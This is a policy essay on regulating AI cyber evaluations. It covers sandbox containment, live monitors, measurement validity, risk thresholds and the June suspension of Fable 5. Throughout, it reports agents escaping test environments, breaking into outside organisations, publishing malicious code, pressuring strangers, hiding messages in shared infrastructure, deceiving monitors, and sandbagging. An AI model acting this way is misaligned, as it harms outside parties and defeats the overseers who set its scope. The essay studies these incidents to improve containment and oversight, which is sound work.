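Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still uncertain in late July whether the framework would be "truly voluntary after all". The framework is legally voluntary because the order sets no penalty for refusing. But the government also awards contracts and helps choose which trusted partners get early access to a model, so a company that depends on federal business is less free to refuse than one that doesn't.

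Ropes & Gray expected companies that stayed out of voluntary testing to face informal pressure and damage to their reputations, particularly if their competitors joined. It compared the order with California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which formally covers only companies selling to the state but could shape what other customers expect. A widely used voluntary test could also become part of the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects in a negligence case. A developer might then take the test mainly to protect itself from lawsuits.

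This pressure can be hard to separate from politics. When Trump signed the order, Anthropic was in a legal fight with his administration over a Pentagon contract, and the White House had reportedly asked it not to widen access to Mythos. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach. But he told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with.

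If developers take part because they fear losing contracts, their participation is weak evidence that goodwill is enough. Such pressure could also discourage the candour that voluntary testing is supposed to protect. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could protect developers more than an informal request does, but a statute that simply gave the NSA the same discretion would offer much less protection.

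## The case for regulating how tests are run

A cyber evaluation can harm people who never agreed to take part, whether the developer runs it voluntarily or because the government requires it. A third position in the debate is that a government should make these evaluations safe before it requires or encourages more of them. Supporters of mandatory testing and supporters of voluntary testing can both accept this, since even a small chance of a damaging escape can cancel out the benefit of testing.

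Much of the case rests on how ordinary the summer's mistakes were. In *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Axios reported that security specialists said the failures were preventable. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security firm Acalvio, said that when a safety test depends entirely on its surroundings, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model".

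### From shared standards to permits

AISI holds a mild version of this view. It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for them. Irregular also wants shared standards. In August it promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, including when a test should have internet access, though The Record noted that the firm gave no publication date. OpenAI said it would contribute, and planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers.

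The US and Australian governments have published detailed but voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST (the US standards agency that houses CAISI), NSA and CISA, lists ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test sandboxes. It covers training as well as evaluation, which is useful because OpenAI's agents first misused Artifactory during training. The Australian government followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which focuses on higher-risk tests, including those with reduced safeguards.

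Anthropic has more leverage over its own evaluators because it controls access to its models. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asked all of them to commit to these practices and says it also follows them internally.

Some people want controls with legal force. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, lists ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. One is a lack of sufficient controls on training, containment and the internal use of unreleased models, and the committee wants containment to be "enforceable". Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026)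 that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

The strictest option would be to require evaluators to get a permit before running a very capable model with reduced safeguards. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous training or internal use would give officials a similar power, although he did not design it for cyber evaluations.

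Guidance is easier than law to update as testing methods change, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone is following it. When Irregular described its improvements in a post, Woodward complained to The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." A reasonable compromise would be a law that requires a few results, such as verified isolation and a working way to stop a run, with an agency keeping the technical details up to date. The law would have to cover public bodies too, since one of the summer's accidents happened at AISI.

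### Sealing the test environment

Anthropic wants cyber evaluations to run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access except to the model's API, through which the evaluator's software sends the model text and receives its replies. Evaluators should verify this set-up before every evaluation. This would have prevented the intrusions from Irregular's test environments, where the prompt described a sealed network but nobody had confirmed that it was sealed. Evaluators can do a basic check in minutes by trying to reach an outside address from the model's machine before starting the model.

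A check like that would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory. Anthropic therefore also wants partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, and then try to escape, before the evaluation starts. Partners should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the rehearsal closely, and it should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

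A rehearsal might have revealed the flaw in Artifactory, although a short one could miss a flaw that takes an agent days to find. Rehearsals are also dangerous themselves. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using AI to attack the controls only where actions outside the permitted scope could not harm critical systems.

OpenAI could also have removed that escape route by copying the necessary packages into each sandbox in advance. The three US agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, and limits on communication between agents. OpenAI's agents could build a message board because they all shared Artifactory, which remained in place after each run ended. If the evaluator had given each run its own store and deleted it afterwards, the agents would have had nowhere obvious to leave messages.

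Sandbox errors seem to be common even when they cause no accident. When Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. This is a good reason to check a sandbox before each evaluation instead of certifying it once.

### Internet access and written scope

Checking the isolation would have made no difference to AISI's test, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but not in its cyber ranges. The American guidance recommends a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

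A gateway that let AISI's agents only download tools would have blocked the file-transfer service that a Mythos 5 agent used to contact people and the service that GPT-5.6 Sol used to expose its server to the internet. GitHub is harder because it offers useful tools and is also where the Mythos 5 agent pressed a stranger to accept malicious code. The gateway would have to allow downloads from GitHub but block logins, uploads and messages.

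Anthropic also wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still makes sense, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to think the real internet is part of the exercise.

The best evidence for clear scope comes from Claude Opus 4.7's attack on the company whose name matched its fictional target. Anthropic replayed parts of the attack after changing what the model could see:

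| Change to the original transcript | Replays in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

These figures include replays in which the model only read pages or data. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a direct prohibition stopped every attack.

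Written scope can't be expected to work as well everywhere. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face knowingly ignored their instructions, and the Australian government cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Written scope is still worth requiring because it takes little effort to write and gives whoever is watching the run a standard to check it against.

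Irregular plans to recheck the names of its fictional companies before each run to avoid another clash. Evaluators could avoid most of this work by using web address endings that the public cannot register, such as ".test" and ".example", though the target would look slightly less realistic.

### Tasks that a model can finish or abandon

Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution, and AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. These checks address the apparently impossible tasks that probably contributed to the Hugging Face attack. They would also have found the faulty prompts in AISI's test, although those prompts were only part of the cause.

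An evaluator that planted the flaw can run a known solution each time the environment starts to prove that the task is solvable. It can't do this when testing a model on current commercial software, because nobody knows whether there is a flaw to find, so the model needs a way to give up in those tests.

The January 2026 incident illustrates the case for regulating how tests are run. Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into another organisation's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information, and stopped only when its token budget ran out. A working abort command would probably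 have helped, but checking the task beforehand would not have.

### Watching a run and stopping it

AISI's agents began acting outside their scope on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until 28 July. Its general security monitoring then detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within an hour. Live monitoring of the agents' actions could have let staff step in much sooner. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the company's own incidents.

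Monitoring a hacking test is difficult because the permitted activity looks like an attack. Irregular reported that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would produce at least 100 false alarms for every real incident, and staff might start to ignore it. In a sealed test, evaluators can use a simpler alarm that goes off when any unexpected traffic leaves the environment.

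Monitors can also make mistakes by believing the model's claims. The Anthropic monitor that had accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation did much better when researchers hid the model's written reasoning from it. In another incident, however, the reasoning revealed the harm. Evaluators would benefit from running one monitor that sees the reasoning and one that sees only the actions.

An alarm is of little use if staff don't know when to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue despite unauthorised access. A rule that any unauthorised access stops the run would have ended it two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

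NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" broadly enough to support such a rule. The definition includes significant actions that nobody told the AI to take and that break the operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. The agencies also recommend verifying and strengthening containment before restarting. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory without understanding how the agents had used it, so a rule on restarting should require an explanation of what happened as well as a repair.

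### Credentials and contractors

Anthropic wants evaluators to keep API keys outside the test environment, and the Australian government recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. These precautions are sensible, but they do more to protect the evaluator's own systems than anyone else's. They would have prevented little of the known harm to outsiders, because models mostly used credentials that belonged to their victims or came from accounts the models had created.

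Clearer terms with contractors would have helped more. A written record of the set-up could have specified who was responsible for checking Irregular's connection. Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing on such details with customers. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of tests with outside testers, handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and sets the conditions for stopping a test.

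Stricter terms make most sense for contractors with the most dangerous access. The British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts for a paper on outside evaluators and produced an "Access–Risk Matrix". Such a matrix could help a developer or regulator decide which evaluators need the strongest controls.

Contracts could also address the shortage of time. Irregular typically has about 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for a long trial run of the sandbox. A contractor that asks for an extra week may lose the work to one that doesn't. A rule that applied to every contractor would remove that disadvantage.

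### Anthropic's replication

Containment would matter less if models reliably stayed within their scope. To see how newer models behave, Anthropic re-created its worst incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, in a simulation that also drew on its other incidents and AISI's. The task had no permitted solution. An AI auditor simulated the surroundings and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system.

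The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did at least one of these things in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, each did so in just over 20%. Results also varied between kinds of test. In a separate set of simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape its sandbox. An evaluator that relaxed containment because of that result would have been unprepared for the model's behaviour in the hacking exercise.

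The 80% figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would cause harm in an ordinary evaluation, because the auditor was actively encouraging bad behaviour. This probably raised the rates, and Anthropic doesn't know how often models meet such conditions elsewhere. In every harmful run, the model also expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake, and it was right. Harming simulated people is much less worrying than harming real ones, but Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same judgment when it was on the real internet.

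Part of the difference between models may come from how Anthropic trained them. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released a version trained without them, mainly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. Outside evaluators can't easily know about choices like this, so they should design the test environment as if the model might ignore the limits set for it.

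### The cost in realism

Sealed tests may understate what a model could do for a real attacker. Irregular argues that internet access is "at times critical" for a realistic evaluation. A model that fails without it might succeed if it could look up a flaw or download a tool. If a developer released the model because of the sealed result, the mistake could do far more damage than an accident during testing.

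*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes the rule that a claim about a model's behaviour in deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. Under this rule, a test run without internet access can't establish that a model would be harmless with access.

Testing without internet access is much less of a problem when the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy offline, and internet access would hardly have made that result less alarming. The models that are most dangerous to connect would often have the least need for access to show what they can do. Evaluators could therefore begin with a sealed test and consider internet access only if the model fails and a better answer might change a decision.

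When a test does need the internet, evaluators can build replica services. Mythos 5 could have published its package to a private replica of PyPI, and the evaluators would have learned almost as much about its abilities without endangering anyone. But replicas are expensive and incomplete. They could also encourage models to mistake the real internet for a replica, as some did in 2026. Anthropic's internal research model made this mistake after spending a long time checking whether the internet was real. The more convincing replicas a model has seen, the more reasonable that conclusion becomes, so a replica still needs a secure barrier around it.

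Filtered internet access is more realistic but easier to abuse. A request that appears only to read a web page can carry an attack, because a hacker can hide commands in the address. Allowing access only to a short list of download sites is therefore much safer than allowing read-only access to the whole web.

Evaluators could also give the model files without connecting it to the internet. When the model requests a tool, a separate system would fetch it, log the download and pass it into the sandbox. This is slow if a person has to approve each request, but evaluators could see from the log how much the model relied on outside tools instead of having to work it out from the transcript.

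None of these methods fully reproduces an attacker's ability to deceive real people. Evaluators could study that ability with volunteers, but testing it on strangers is hard to justify.

### Live tests in finance

Financial regulators already allow realistic attacks on working systems. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors select important banks and other financial firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. The testers imitate criminals or hostile states and attack the live systems behind the firm's critical functions. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the firm's defenders don't know it is a test.

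A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and manages its risks. The team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens to damage data or interrupt an important service. The firm proposes the scope and a public authority validates it. Outside testers need relevant experience, references and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. TIBER-EU, the framework that European central banks developed for these tests, gives blackmail and bribing employees as examples of forbidden methods. Afterwards, the firm submits its findings and a plan to fix the weaknesses.

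AI evaluators could adopt several of these arrangements, especially having someone other than the tester approve the scope and naming a person with the authority to stop the test. A company could also volunteer its own systems as a realistic target for a model.

The comparison with bank testing fails because Hugging Face did not consent to the test. A bank knows about the attack in advance, helps set its limits and benefits from the findings. Hugging Face had none of these advantages, and its staff could not suspend a test they didn't know about. Human testers also risk their careers and reputations if they exceed their scope, a risk that thousands of copies of a model don't face.

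A bank's test has to use its live systems because it measures that bank's defences. An AI cyber evaluation measures the model's ability to attack, and can often do so on a copy of a system, so there is less reason to accept any risk to a working one.

### Containment levels in biology

Biological research is a closer comparison in one respect, because an escape mainly threatens people outside the laboratory. Laboratories in many countries use four levels of containment, from Level 1 for organisms unlikely to make people ill to Level 4 for organisms such as the Ebola virus. Level 4 requires filtered air and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

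Britain's rules on genetically modified organisms impose stricter legal duties on laboratories for riskier work. A laboratory must assess each project, assign it to one of four risk classes and register its premises with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. It must also notify the HSE of each class 2 project, get consent before starting a class 3 or 4 project, and report serious accidents.

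A government could grade cyber evaluations in the same way, according to how capable the model is, which safeguards are still on and what access it has to outside systems. Testing a weak model might require only an ordinary sandbox, while testing one of the strongest models with its filters off might require a permit.

The HSE can take 45 days to decide on a class 3 project even at premises it has already approved for such work. A contractor with 72 hours couldn't wait that long for each evaluation. It would be more practical to issue a permit for the test facility and require notice of individual tests, with separate consent only for unusual risks such as open internet access.

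Biologists can often choose a containment level from what they already know about an organism. But evaluators run cyber evaluations partly to find out what a model can do, so its risk class would be uncertain at the start. They could use the previous model as a guide, but AISI had relied on earlier models when it judged internet access acceptable. It would be safer to start with strict containment and relax it as results came in.

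Unlike a virus in a laboratory, an AI agent can also search for a way out of its containment. A sandbox that held last month's model may not hold a more capable one, so an inspection would go out of date quickly. AI is easier to contain in one way, because an evaluator can end a run in seconds, but that doesn't remove packages, accounts or messages that the agent has left elsewhere.

Permits can also fail for mundane reasons. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright research site in Surrey, which held a government licence to work with the virus. Health and Safety Executive investigators traced the probable route to leaking drains. The organisations responsible had discussed replacing the old pipes, but nobody had funded the work. A permit for cyber evaluations would need to specify who must check the network connection and who pays to fix it.

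## Whether the tests measure danger well enough for legal use

A perfectly contained test can still produce a misleading score. This matters more once the score has legal consequences, because a developer could lose the right to sell a model over a score that another evaluator would not have obtained.

Drink-driving law shows what a measurement needs before a court can rely on it. In many countries, a driver whose breath test is over the limit is guilty even if they drove faultlessly. This is fair because the device measures alcohol (validity), a second device would give nearly the same reading (repeatability), and research links the limit to the risk of a crash. Cyber evaluations fall short on all three, although evaluators could fix some of the problems cheaply.

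### How much of a score belongs to the model

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a hacking score came from the model and how much from the software around it. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine weaknesses in it, each of a different type, along with some harmless code that looked suspicious. They then built a system around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The largest open-weight models have more than a trillion.

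In the full system, seven copies of the model read the code in different roles while conventional software searched it for risky patterns. The system also fed the running program unusual inputs, some prepared by hand, and a standard tool reported any memory errors. The full system found all nine weaknesses in about four minutes on a laptop.

The researchers then removed the pattern search, the handmade inputs and a step that tidied up the model's labels. Without them, the model found none of the nine planted weaknesses by crash verification, which required it to write an input that made the program fail. On the easier measure of pointing to the faulty line, it found two, and it named the type of weakness correctly for only one. The crash verification score is a little harsh, because one of the nine weaknesses was a password written into the code, which wouldn't normally crash a program.

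The perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers refined the system over five versions against the same nine weaknesses. The handmade parts therefore drew partly on the researchers' own knowledge of the answers. The experiment shows that a model and scaffold can score well together even when the model contributes almost nothing, but it doesn't show that a clever scaffold makes a tiny model dangerous to unfamiliar software.

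The evidence about stronger models comes from AgentFlow, another team's project that Riegler and colleagues cite. The same model's success rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. An automated search for better scaffolds also helped an open-weight model find ten previously unknown flaws in a real web browser. That search ran for a week on 192 graphics processors, far more computing power than a hobbyist is likely to have.

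These results are a problem for any rule that names models, including the US order that labels a model "covered" according to a classified benchmark. A model could score below the threshold with the government's scaffold and well above it with an attacker's. Another could cross the threshold mainly because its evaluator built an excellent scaffold. Models still matter a great deal, though. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Riegler and colleagues did not vary the size of the model and do not claim that systems matter more than models. A rule can reasonably name models if evaluators test them with a strong scaffold and describe that scaffold when they publish the score.

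### A duty on whoever controls the system

Riegler and colleagues propose that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do, which in their experiment is the builder of the scaffold. EU law has no clear place for this role. European Commission guidance treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a scaffold uses no training compute. Many of the EU's duties also begin when a system reaches the market, which may never happen with a scaffold that a company uses only for internal testing.

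The proposal works well for evaluators. AISI and Irregular choose the scaffold and token budget for their tests, so they could repeat a test without the handmade parts and report both results. This would cost little and would show regulators how much the result depends on those parts.

This approach works less well when control is divided. If a security firm builds a scaffold around a model it rents from OpenAI, the firm controls the scaffold, but OpenAI can change the model and see how other customers use it, so neither alone can foresee how the system will behave. Riegler and colleagues partly address this by leaving some duties with the developer, which would publish its test results as a lower limit on the model's abilities, disclose how it obtained them, and keep monitoring models it still hosts.

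The duty the researchers propose would cover people who report or rely on capability figures, including companies that test models before buying them. They acknowledge that it would not stop a criminal from assembling a scaffold, so they still consider restrictions on models necessary. Their proposal would make a rule about models more accurate without replacing it.

### Errors in both directions

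Scores from a small number of runs are hard to repeat. Suppose a law restricted any model that completed a cyber range in at least half of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 40% would meet that threshold about 37% of the time in a test of ten runs, but only about 3% of the time in a test of 100. A test of 100 runs would cost about $17,000 if each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, so a regulator could easily require more than ten.

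Extra runs don't help if the test itself changes. Riegler and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview scored 73% on AISI's expert-level tasks, then 68.6% in AISI's comparison with GPT-5.5 later in April. A legal threshold of 70% would have covered the model under the first result but not the second. A benchmark's name may also be too vague for a statute. MindFort described ExploitBench as a set of 20 flaws, while *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as a set of 41.

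Some errors make a model look weaker than it is. One is weak elicitation, in which a poor scaffold or a small token budget hides what the model can do. The AgentFlow figures suggest that an evaluator might measure 20% where a more skilled attacker would get 80%.

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test to hide its true abilities, often to avoid oversight. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "sandbagging". To sandbag, a model has to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation.

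A hacking test still works when the model knows it is being tested, because the prompt often makes it obvious that the task is an exercise. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, so it wasn't hiding that ability. Knowing it is a test is a bigger problem when the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests or stays within its scope, because the model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Models can also behave worse when they think they are in a test, as in the summer's incidents, when they dismissed real systems as simulations. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than a successful attack.

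Other errors make a model look stronger than it is. GPT-6 Astra's results on ExploitBench suggest that a model may already know some of the answers from its training. Riegler and colleagues found a simpler leak in their own work, where an early version of their software read the names of the weaknesses from comments in the code and reported a false score of 100%. They caught the mistake, but a busy regulator might have missed it. Someone should audit the scoring code before a score has any legal effect.

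Tests also become too easy as models improve. Liu and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reported in February 2026 that models hit a "distinct capability ceiling" on CyBench and consistently failed tasks that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. Less than two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which completed every task in it. Models are also improving on The Last Ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that by July the strongest closed models were completing it in six or seven of every ten attempts, and that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had completed it in one of ten. A test that every leading model passes can still confirm a minimum level of ability, but it no longer shows which model is the most dangerous.

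### Setting a threshold tied to harm

Developers set most of the thresholds in use today, and they word them loosely. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that companies relied on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", often without saying what they were comparing the model with. Some policies also left unclear whether the attacker using the model was a novice or an expert. A few companies have been more precise. Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and an early OpenAI policy used a doubling of an operator's productivity, a threshold OpenAI later dropped.

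Jackson and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a probability. Analysts break a threshold into parts such as the model's skill, attackers' access to the model and the quality of defences. They then use incident data, test results and expert opinion to estimate how each part affects the others. When new evidence arrives, the network recalculates the probability of harm.

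An invented example shows how one update works. Suppose officials believe there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into typical, defended company networks. If it can, they expect a 10% chance that someone will use it in a $1 billion attack within a year. If it can't, they expect a 1% chance. Before any test, the overall chance of such an attack is

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 2.8%.

The model then completes a cyber range. Officials think a capable model would do so 90% of the time. They think a model that can't break into defended networks would still do so 15% of the time, because the range has no active defenders. The chance that the model is capable rises to

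(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 60%.

The chance of a $1 billion attack rises to 6.4%. If the law required a closer review above 5%, this model would get one. But the answer depends heavily on how good the test is:

| Assumption about the test | Chance of attack if the model passes | Chance of attack if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Easier test: a model that isn't capable passes 40% of the time | 4.2% | 1.4% |
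| Weaker elicitation: a capable model passes 50% of the time | 5.1% | 2.2% |

A pass on the easier test no longer triggers a review. If elicitation is weaker, a fail gives little reassurance because it lowers the estimate only from 2.8% to 2.2%.

Real figures for these assumptions are scarce. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Their case study is on phishing, where there is better evidence of how people respond to an attack. In one experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. Comparable figures for attacks on defended networks would be much harder to collect.

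A company could also choose its starting assumptions to get the answer it wanted, but a regulator could see those assumptions in the network and challenge them. It is much easier to argue about whether 15% is too low than about whether an improvement is "meaningful". The mathematics can't settle whether 5% is the right limit, because that is a political decision about how much risk the public should bear.

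### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without any published threshold. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected defenders.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

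The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, wrote that officials had reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards. Anthropic later attributed the finding to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary.

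Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern and the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports of a much worse bypass that exposed the ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also attributed the order to the company's response to the concerns, which the official said had damaged the government's trust.

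In Anthropic's later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating an exploit, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

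Almost all the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. CAISI could have provided a more independent account, but AI Safety Newsletter reported that officials had told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI did still appear in July. On the public evidence, the finding looks too weak to justify withdrawing a product from every user, though the government may have had better evidence that it didn't share.

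More testing before release probably wouldn't have prevented the dispute. Anthropic says the US government, AISI and others had already spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides had no agreed way to judge what a successful jailbreak meant.

A simple success rate would not have been enough to measure danger in another experiment by Riegler and colleagues. They used five copies of their tiny model to attack two older models, making 225 attempts on each to get help with explosives, phishing or hacking. AI judges counted 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, so a rule that rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both. One of the researchers then read the attempts counted as successes and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of all the attempts on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude.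 The AI judges had often counted Claude's neatly structured refusals as successes. The zero depends on one person's reading, and three automated graders using a published standard put Claude's rate between 1.9% and 11.6%, but all three still rated GPT-4o as considerably worse.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The first criterion is how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, and one that adds nothing scores zero. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June jailbreak would score at or near zero.

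This scale has a weakness because the existing tools it compares a model with include other AI models. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each new model with the last can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Once several models can write a dangerous exploit, unlocking that ability in another scores zero, even if the public was much safer before any of them could do it. A regulator therefore needs to compare a model with today's tools to see whether restricting it would help, and with the tools available on a fixed date or with human attackers to see how much the overall danger has grown.

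### What the law can do with an imperfect score

Supporters of a mandate can fairly reply that an imperfect test is better than none. The Zero Energy results gave defenders a useful warning despite the range's flaws. Without tests, governments would have to rely on developers' claims or wait for attacks. This argument is convincing when a mistake is easy to correct, but much less so when a low score leads officials to relax or a high score takes a product away from millions of people.

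The evidence is already good enough to justify compulsory disclosure. A law could require developers to publish their scores along with the scaffold's main features, the token budget, the number of runs and which safeguards were on. Readers could then discount weak results. Details that would help an attacker could go only to the government.

A high score on one well-designed test is enough to justify a closer review. The regulator could ask a second evaluator to repeat the test with active defenders, and could limit access to the model in the meantime. A false alarm would cost the developer some weeks of sales and might delay defenders' access to the model, but neither loss would be permanent. A low score should carry less weight, because weak elicitation and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) both hide ability. Passing a test should therefore not protect a developer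 from a later review or from liability.

No single current score could support a ban on release. The Zero Energy results come close for small, poorly monitored networks, but they don't show that the model could reliably beat a company's security team or that the public could get past the model's safeguards. A ban should require evidence on both points, agreement from a second evaluator, and a comparison of the model with what attackers can already use.

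Sometimes a government will have to act before it has all that. A law could allow a short emergency suspension on weaker evidence if officials gave the developer that evidence in writing and the order expired within days unless independent tests supported it. Under such a law, the government could still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to give the developer the Amazon report and quickly find out whether weaker models could do the same things.

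## Which models a legal duty would reach, and when

Most proposals for compulsory cyber evaluations apply just before a developer releases a model. The U.S. Senate text of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill bars anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without joining a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law also relied on a compulsory test before release. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not have blocked a model under this plan, and that a developer could have gone ahead with the release if CAISI missed its deadline.

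Release is a convenient trigger for a legal duty because everyone can see when it happens. But several of the models that caused trouble in 2026 had not been released, and developers never meant to release some of them.

### Models that stay inside the company

A duty triggered by release would not have covered the three internal research models involved in the year's incidents while they stayed internal. One did most of the damage to Hugging Face. On 19 July a second, from the same family as Astra, found keys left by earlier agents, regained administrator control of Artifactory and then took over a research cluster. OpenAI did not intend to release either of these models. The third was the Anthropic model that scanned about 9,000 targets.

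A legal duty would have reached Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, but it would not have helped with the January break-in, because that happened during a cyber evaluation before the release.

The SAFE AI Act would trigger the duty earlier, at internal use. Much would depend on how the Act defined internal use, because only a few OpenAI staff used the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and they used it for research. A broad definition would cover that use, but the duty might just have required a test like ExploitGym.

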